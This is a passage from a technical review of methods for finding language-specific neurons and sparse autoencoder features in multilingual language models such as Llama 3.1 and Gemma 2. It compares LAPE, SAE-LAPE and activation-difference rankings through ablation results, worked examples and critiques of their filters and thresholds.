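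The two methods differ most on English. Ablating LAPE's 61 English neurons does no measurable damage to English, while ablating the new method's 188 raises its negative log-likelihood by 1.47. For Chinese, ablating LAPE's neurons raises negative log-likelihood by 0.33 and ablating the new method's raises it by only 0.01, because the new method assigns most Chinese neurons to a group shared with Japanese. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons in that group, which a test of only single-language neurons would miss, raises negative log-likelihood by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

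Ablating the neurons also reduced task accuracy in the target language. On a reading test, accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points with the new method and 2.8 with LAPE. On maths problems, it fell by 9.4 and 7.0 points respectively. Accuracy in the other languages barely changed. LAPE neurons therefore do affect task performance in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas they did not in Le and Li's tests on LLaMA-2 7B.

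Results were similar in Llama 3.1 70B and in Aya-23 8B, a model trained specifically for many languages. All of the study's experiments use the same seven languages and gated models, so the method may work differently in models without gates or with more closely related languages.

### What it means to switch a neuron off

Replacing an activation with another language's average removes information and can also send the model a false signal. The study repeated its test using zeros as the replacement, which shows how much the false signal matters. The table shows the damage to the target language in Llama 3.1 8B.

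| Language | LAPE neurons | Set to zero | Set to average | Overlap-based neurons | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
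| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Total neurons, average damage | 4,587 | 0.406 | 0.568 | 2,972 | 0.373 | 1.198 |

Ablating the overlap-based neurons does about twice as much damage as ablating LAPE's if activations are replaced with averages, but slightly less damage than ablating LAPE's if they are replaced with zeros. There are fewer overlap-based neurons, so zeroing them still does more damage per neuron, but only 2.4 times as much, compared with 4.9 times when averages are used.

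Nearly all the damage to English disappears when the neurons are set to zero, which is a normal value for them on English text. Their average on the other languages is much higher than normal for English. The large damage shows that the model predicts English text worse when these neurons signal that the text is not English. It does not show that the model needs their output to predict English, in the way that it seems to need the Japanese neurons to predict Japanese.

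A steering experiment in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* supports this reading. The experimenters tried to change the model's output language by setting the source language's neurons to their average activation in other languages and the target language's neurons to their average activation in the target language. Switching from English to another language succeeded in 75% of cases with the English neurons whose average activation on English text is negative, 15% with those whose average is positive, and 1% with LAPE's neurons. Switching into English succeeded in 71% of cases with the negative neurons, 96% with the positive ones, and 97% with LAPE's. LAPE therefore finds neurons that help the model produce English but misses those that help it switch to another language.

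As a control, the study shifted random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This caused average damage of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, and did no more damage in the target language than in the others. This is strong evidence that the damage depends on which neurons are changed and not just on the size of the change, although the test does not distinguish the effect of removing a signal from that of adding a false one.

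Setting a language's neurons to zero can also promote that language instead of suppressing it. Rahmanisa and colleagues gave models incomplete Indonesian sentences and measured how often changing another language's neurons made the answer in that language more likely relative to the Indonesian one. Setting the English neurons to zero did so in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Setting them to a low value, their 10th percentile in the sentence, did so in only 5% to 34%. English neurons may usually be slightly negative on Indonesian text, in which case setting them to zero raises their activation. Zeroing Tamil or Thai neurons almost never had this effect, so the explanation cannot be the same for all languages.

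Mondal and colleagues also prefer the 10th percentile to zero because it does more damage in some of their tests. But greater damage does not mean that an intervention is better at turning a neuron off. In a gated layer, zero removes the neuron's contribution entirely, while a constant negative value still contributes something. Zero is therefore the better choice for testing whether the model needs a neuron's output. Another language's average is more suitable for testing whether the model uses the neuron to tell languages apart.

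### Is damage per neuron a fair yardstick?

Dividing damage by the number of neurons is reasonable for finding a small set with a large effect. It is less useful for judging whether a method labels neurons correctly, because a method that selects only the strongest neurons will score well even if it misses many others.

The result also depends on the averaging method. The 4.9 comes from computing the damage per neuron for each language and then averaging over languages. Dividing the total damage by the total number of neurons gives 3.3. The higher figure depends heavily on English, where LAPE has almost no effect, and drops to 3.6 when English is excluded.

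A deeper problem is that replacing two groups of neurons together can cause more damage than the sum of replacing each alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE and the overlap method both select the same 989 neurons. Replacing the activations of only these neurons causes average damage of 0.265, and replacing those of LAPE's other 3,598 causes 0.103. The sum is 0.37, but replacing all of LAPE's neurons together causes 0.57. Replacing the overlap method's other 1,983 neurons causes 0.295, which brings the sum with the shared neurons to 0.56, but replacing all of its neurons together causes 1.20. The model can apparently compensate for the loss of some of these neurons as long as others remain. If so, there is no correct way to divide the total damage among individual neurons.

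*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoided part of this problem by giving every method the same number of neurons. It compared the methods' selectivity, the ratio of intended to unintended damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap method was 4 to 8 times as selective as LAPE, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times as selective as Zhang and colleagues' method. In SmolLM3 3B, it was 18 to 32 times as selective as LAPE.

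These ratios are less precise than they look, because their denominator, the damage to other languages, is close to zero. For the 2,972 single-language neurons in Llama 3.1, that damage averages 0.006, so a change of a few thousandths could halve or double the selectivity. The study reports two values for the same neurons on the same text, 198 and 274, apparently because it averages over languages at different stages of the calculation. Separate plots of the damage to the target language and to the other languages would be clearer, with results for several set sizes and for replacing activations with both zeros and averages.

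### Does ablation validate the score?

An ablation test evaluates a whole set of neurons, but LAPE scores each one separately. If ablating a set of 800 French neurons causes damage, all of them may matter a little, or a hundred of them may cause most of the damage. The comparison above suggests that LAPE's sets are uneven. The 989 neurons that both methods select do more than twice as much damage as the 3,598 that only LAPE selects, and almost none of it affects other languages. The larger group still damages its target languages about five times as much as the others, so its labels carry some information, but most neurons that LAPE labels as language-specific have a fairly weak effect.

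The same comparison shows that a neuron with a high LAPE score can still have a language-specific role. Ablating the 1,983 neurons that only the overlap method selects does more damage to their target languages than ablating LAPE's 3,598, and very little to other languages. Some of the 1,983 may have just missed LAPE's cutoff, but others have nearly equal activation probabilities in all languages, so LAPE would not select them at any reasonable cutoff.

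Ablation therefore supports a limited use of the score. In most of the models tested, very active neurons with very low entropy include many that matter mainly for one language or a few related ones. These experiments do not show whether a neuron with a score of 0.6 is more language-specific than one with a score of 0.9. When Tang and colleagues increased the share of French neurons from 0 to 10%, every larger set still contained the neurons with the lowest scores, which could have caused much of the damage.

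Researchers could learn more by switching off only the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons, then only the next 1%, and so on, while matching these bands for layer and activation rate. If the damage became steadily less selective from one band to the next, LAPE would be useful as a scale. If selectivity dropped sharply after the first band, LAPE would be better treated as a way to find a small group of unusual neurons.

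## Scoring and selecting sparse autoencoder features

The LAPE formula works unchanged for SAE features, but the cutoffs Tang and colleagues used for neurons do not. In the SAEs Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B, features activate so rarely that the 95th percentile of their activation probabilities is only 0.0007, compared with about 0.5 for neurons.

Such a filter would remove at least a quarter of the features. By definition, 5% of the values lie above the 95th percentile, and with 15 languages, these values can belong to at most 75% of the features. Andrylie and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they say that the filter excludes almost nothing. Its main problem is that it lets through many features that are hardly ever active. The next step of the neuron procedure would keep the 1% of features with the lowest LAPE, about 21,000 of the 2.1 million features in the model's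 16 layers. Many of these would probably be rarely active features whose few activations happened to fall in one language.

The assignment rule would also fail because it uses the same threshold. A feature active on 80% of French tokens and 0.1% of Spanish tokens would count as both French and Spanish.

### The new selection rule

SAE-LAPE, the version for SAE features, replaces both cutoffs. It has four steps:

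1. Compute each feature's activation probability in every language, and its LAPE.
2. Keep the features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language. An example is a short text, about 40 tokens long on average.
3. Assign each remaining feature to every language in which its activation probability is at least half of its highest one.
4. Call the feature language-specific if this leaves exactly one language.

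In symbols, the third step gives feature $j$ the languages

$$L_j = \{\,k : p_{j,k} \ge 0.5 \max_m p_{j,m}\,\}$$

A feature that is active on 80% of French tokens, 38% of Spanish tokens, 30% of Italian tokens and no tokens in other languages is French-specific, because the Spanish and Italian rates are both below 40%, half the French rate. If it were active on 41% of Spanish tokens instead, it would be a shared feature of French and Spanish, although its LAPE would rise only from 1.005 to 1.012.

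Andrylie and colleagues chose 50% to ensure that no other language comes close to half of the maximum, but this threshold does not quite ensure that, since 38% is close to half of 80%. They chose 98% so that the selected features would be active in most examples of a language.

### Where the entropy went

None of the last three steps uses LAPE. As the paper describes the method, the entropy in its name does not affect which features it selects, but helps describe them afterwards. Andrylie and colleagues report that most selected features have low LAPE, and that features with lower LAPE tend to have more accurate automatic descriptions.

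The follow-up paper, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, is less clear on this point. It describes low entropy as a condition for selection and sets the entropy of features that fail the filters to infinity, which would make sense if a later step ranked features by entropy. But its listed settings include an entropy cutoff only for neurons, and without a cutoff, ranking the features would not change which ones are selected.

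The selected features often have low entropy, but the rule does not guarantee it. In the earlier examples, a unit with nearly the highest possible entropy counted as French-specific, while one with low entropy was excluded because French and Spanish shared it. An entropy cutoff would exclude the first unit and select the second.

Dropping the cutoff has advantages. The percentage of features selected can differ between models. Adding a language in which our French example feature is active on 5% of tokens raises its LAPE but does not change its label. The bias of entropy estimates from small samples also no longer affects the selection, because the selection does not use LAPE.

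### What the rule selects

Andrylie and colleagues applied these steps to 15 languages, with 1,000 to 3,000 examples in each. They found 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, about one in 3,900, and 503 features shared by two or more languages.

Every feature that passes the filters has at least one associated language, the one in which it is most active. If the two counts come from the same filters, only 1,043 features passed, or 0.05% of the total, and slightly more than half of those are language-specific. It would then be fair to say both that "language-specific features are extremely rare" among all features and that "most frequently active features are language-specific" among those that passed.

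Most language-specific features, and most features shared by two to eight languages, are in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine to fifteen languages are mostly in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues take this as support for Tang and colleagues' proposal about neurons, that languages share a common representation between the first and last layers. The late layers fit this idea well, but there are relatively few language-specific features near the input, as with BLOOM's neurons. Such features may exist but respond to particular words or endings, which would make them too rare to pass the filters.

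Andrylie and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of languages' feature sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The Romance languages have very similar sets, as do Russian and Bulgarian. English is closest to German, and Japanese, Korean and Chinese are moderately similar. These values need a baseline, because a feature shared by all 15 languages raises the similarity of every pair. Differences between pairs are informative, but a moderate similarity may come largely from features that all the languages share.

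The features shared by all 15 languages affect all of them. When the experimenters shifted the layer outputs against these features at every token, by 0.4 times each feature's highest activation, perplexity rose in every language. The rise was about 10% in English and French and 26% in Bulgarian and Turkish, which is less even than the paper's phrase "evenly across languages" suggests. Shifting the outputs by the same amount in the opposite direction also raised perplexity everywhere, by 12% in English and 31% in Turkish. Some of the damage may therefore come from pushing the outputs away from their usual values in either direction, and not from the loss of the features.

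### What the filters leave out

The 10% filter excludes at least 96% of the SAE's 131,072 features, whatever the model has learned. Each token has 32 active features, so the activation probabilities of all the features in a layer add up to 32 for each language. Fewer than 320 features per layer can therefore be active on more than a tenth of the tokens in a language. The filter would exclude at least 96% of the features even if no two languages shared any of those that pass.

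Andrylie and colleagues set the threshold at 10% because they were looking for high-frequency latents, an existing term for SAE features active on more than 10% of all tokens. Applying the threshold to each language separately selects a different set of features. A feature that is active on 80% of French tokens and nowhere else passes the threshold for French, but it is active on only about 5% of tokens in a balanced sample of 15 languages, so it would not be a high-frequency latent in the original sense.

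The 98% filter is often stricter still. If a feature were active on a random 10% of tokens, it would appear in 98.5% of texts that are 40 tokens long, but in only 88% of texts that are 20 tokens long. To reach 98% of the shorter texts, it would have to be active on 18% of tokens. Real activations tend to cluster, which raises the required rate further. The filter's strictness therefore depends on the length of the examples, so a researcher who used whole articles could get a different set of features from the same model. The filter may also be easier to pass for languages that the tokenizer splits into more pieces, because the same sentence has more tokens on which a feature can be active.

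Together, the filters exclude any feature that responds only to particular words, endings or constructions of a language, unless these occur in nearly every sentence. The 540 features are those active on a language in general, and the count does not measure how many narrower features the SAE has for each language.

Some of the reported feature descriptions are therefore puzzling. Andrylie and colleagues mention a Thai feature for the word "Thailand", a Portuguese one for "Brazil", a Hindi one for "Pakistan", and two Korean ones for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. King Sejong cannot appear in 98% of the Korean examples, so if these features passed the filters, they must also be active on much other text, and the descriptions cover only their strongest activations.

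The way the descriptions were made and tested supports this reading. GPT-4.1 wrote each one from the 40 examples with the strongest activations. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in other examples, including ones with weak activations. Its median accuracy was about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. When it predicted that a feature would be active, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the active cases. A "Thailand" feature that is weakly active on most Thai text would produce this pattern.

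### English features and the SAE's training data

German has 13 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B and Russian has 26, while the average over all 15 languages is 36. English, German, French, Spanish and Italian all have fewer than the other ten languages. These five are also the main languages in the SAEs' training text. English makes up 74% of the sample and the other four make up 4% to 8% each.

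Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the SAE learns finer distinctions for languages that are common in its training data, so that English features are more numerous but less frequently active. Suppose an SAE has one feature for formal English and another for conversational English, each active on 60% of the tokens in its own half of the examples. Each would be active on 30% of English tokens and pass the 10% filter, but neither would be active in 98% of English examples. An SAE trained on little Thai might have a single feature for all Thai text, which would pass both filters. A low count of passing features would then mean that the SAE represents a language in more detail.

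Two of the English features that passed, both in the last layer, give some support to this idea. One is most active on conversation and narrative, and the other on lists, dates and references in factual writing. The model evidently has features for styles of English, although these two must also be active, perhaps weakly, outside their own style.

The choice of examples may have contributed to the low counts. The researchers used three collections of text. According to *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, which reuses the setup, English, German, French and Spanish have examples from all three, while Italian and Portuguese have examples from only one. A feature is less likely to be active in 98% of a varied sample than in 98% of a uniform one. This could lower the counts for four of the five languages, but not for Italian, whose features may instead fail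 to be specific because Spanish and Portuguese share them. Repeating the selection with only the collection that covers all 15 languages would separate the effect of the examples from that of the SAE's training data.

In the two Gemma 2 models, English has the fewest language-specific features of any language. The models' SAEs were trained mostly on English, but this cannot fully explain the shortage, because LAPE, which does not use SAEs, also finds a shortage of English-specific neurons.

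### A looser definition of "one language"

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* keeps the 10% and 98% filters but raises the ratio in the assignment rule from 0.5 to 0.8. A feature belongs to a language only if its activation probability for that language is at least 80% of its highest activation probability for any language.

A higher ratio makes single-language features more common, because fewer other languages reach the threshold. With a ratio of 0.8, our French feature would remain French-specific even if its activation probability in Spanish were 41% or 63%. Every feature that is language-specific with a ratio of 0.5 is also language-specific with 0.8, as are some features that are shared with 0.5. On the same texts and SAEs, the count for Llama 3.2 1B could therefore only stay at 540 or rise, up to a limit of 1,043 if no other features pass the filters.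 The two papers use the same name for the method, but their counts of language-specific features are not comparable.

The second change was to count only the 200 strongest active features per token in the Gemma models, because their JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed number of active features. The experimenters expected this to make little difference to the overall trends. But some languages had so few features in Gemma 2 2B that comparisons became unstable, and for some comparisons the experimenters had to include features shared by up to five languages instead of three.

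### When some languages activate more features

A limit on the number of active features also helps because this number can otherwise vary widely between languages. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* trained SAEs with 16,384 features on a later layer of Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages, and measured their activity on the same sentences in 61 languages. In the main version of the model, the average token activates about 645 features in Irish, 398 in Welsh, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. The reason is unclear, though differences in how the tokenizer splits words do not seem to explain the overall pattern.

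The researchers first called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its activations were in one language. This gave 941 features, of which 752 were Irish. They then kept the same model and SAE but adjusted the activations so that every language had the same total, and the number fell to 226. Of these, 93 were Irish, and 40 of the 61 languages had one feature or none.

Cohere Labs describe the adjustment as in the spirit of LAPE, but LAPE does not include it. LAPE compares how often a feature is active per token in each language, regardless of how many other features are active on those tokens. Suppose a feature accounts for one in every 10,000 activations in every language. It has no language preference by that measure, but it would be active seven times as often per token in Irish as in Gujarati. Welsh would reach 62% of the Irish rate, and no other language would reach half. The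 feature would therefore count as shared by Irish and Welsh with a ratio of 0.5, and as specific to Irish with a ratio of 0.8.

One could correct for this by dividing each activation probability by $n_k$, the average number of active features per token in language $k$:

$$\tilde p_{j,k} = \frac{p_{j,k}}{n_k}$$

A TopK SAE does not need the correction, because $n_k$ is the same for every language, but a JumpReLU SAE might need it. The limit of 200 features per token would help only with languages that exceed it. Reporting $n_k$ for each language would show whether the Gemma counts have this problem.

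### Ranking by average activation

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use neither entropy nor activation probabilities. For each feature $s$ and language $L$, they take the feature's average activation on text in that language and subtract the mean of its averages in the other languages:

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

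Here $\mu_s^L$ is the average activation over all tokens in language $L$, including those on which the feature is inactive, and $K$ is the number of languages. The method ranks the features in each layer by $\nu$ and treats the top few as specific to the language. It always selects features for every language, even if none is very specific.

The next table shows how much the two methods' results can differ for the same features. It uses ten languages, as in this study, and four invented features. It assumes that every feature except the second passes the 98% filter.

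| Activity on French | Activity on other languages | $\nu$ for French | SAE-LAPE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of tokens, strength 1 | None | 0.8 | French |
| 5% of tokens, strength 40 | None | 2.0 | Not selected |
| All tokens, strength 10 | All tokens, strength 5 | 5.0 | Shared by all ten |
| 80% of tokens, strength 10 | The same in Spanish, none in the rest | 7.1 | French and Spanish |

The only feature that SAE-LAPE classifies as French has the lowest $\nu$ of the four. Average activation depends on how strongly a feature activates, so $\nu$ tends to be higher for features with large activations, even if they activate rarely or in every language. Being active in one other language also barely lowers a feature's $\nu$, because $\nu$ uses the average over all nine other languages.

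Sharing of this kind does occur, as in six layers of Gemma 2 2B where the second-ranked French feature is also among the top two for Spanish. But most of the top features are probably less ambiguous than those in the table. Deng and colleagues report that in most languages the first feature has a much higher $\nu$ than the rest, and they show one in layer 10 that is strongly active on Chinese and hardly at all on the other languages. They also compare the top features with a random one, whose $\nu$ is close to zero. But nearly any feature would look impressive next to a random one, since most SAE features are almost never active.

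They also tested whether such features respond to individual words or to the surrounding language. They had GPT-4o write five short sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its translation into other languages. After a Spanish beginning, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish features more than the same nouns did alone, and activated the features for their own language less. The effect was larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. Five sentences per language is a small sample, but the result suggests that these features partly follow the language of the whole sentence. If so, a foreign name in a French article could count towards a feature's activation probability for French.

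### Ablating the top features

To test whether the model uses these features, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the model's internal vectors. If $\hat d$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the ablated vector is

$$x' = x - \hat d\,\hat d^{\top} x$$

This removes everything along the direction, including contributions from other features that partly overlap with it, so it is a stronger intervention than setting one feature's activation to zero.

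They removed the top two features for one language in one layer at a time and measured the change in loss (negative log-likelihood). The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on text in the others, though the size of the effect varied a lot between layers. They left English out of these tests because it often behaves differently from other languages.

In some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. Deng and colleagues call such features synergistic. The model can apparently compensate for losing one feature as long as the other remains, as in the neuron experiments with whole distributions. A test that removes one feature at a time can therefore make an important feature look dispensable.

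*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) nevertheless reports that strengthening a single feature per language can switch a model's output from English to French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. According to Andrylie and colleagues, its method also selects features by differences in average activation.

### How much the selections could overlap

The published sets cannot be matched feature by feature. Deng and colleagues used SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, while Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs trained only on the output of the feed-forward layers. Both studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but feature 500 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 500 in another. Andrylie and colleagues discuss the ranking method but do not report how many features it and their own method would both select.

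The number of features each method selects limits how much their selections can overlap. Taking the top two features per layer by $\nu$ in the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B would give each language 32 features across 16 layers. SAE-LAPE finds only 13 for German, so the Jaccard similarity would be at most 0.41, reached if all 13 were among the 32. For Russian, with 26 features, it could reach 0.81. The two sets could also share no features, as the table of invented features shows.

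A feature that is strongly active on most tokens of one language and on little else should score well on both measures, so I expect their top-ranked features to overlap considerably.

Running both methods on the same SAE would settle the question. Gemma 2's SAEs are public, so the comparison would need little beyond the texts already in use. It should cover several values of the 10%, 98% and 50% settings, because low overlap at one setting could mean only that the filters removed features the ranking kept.
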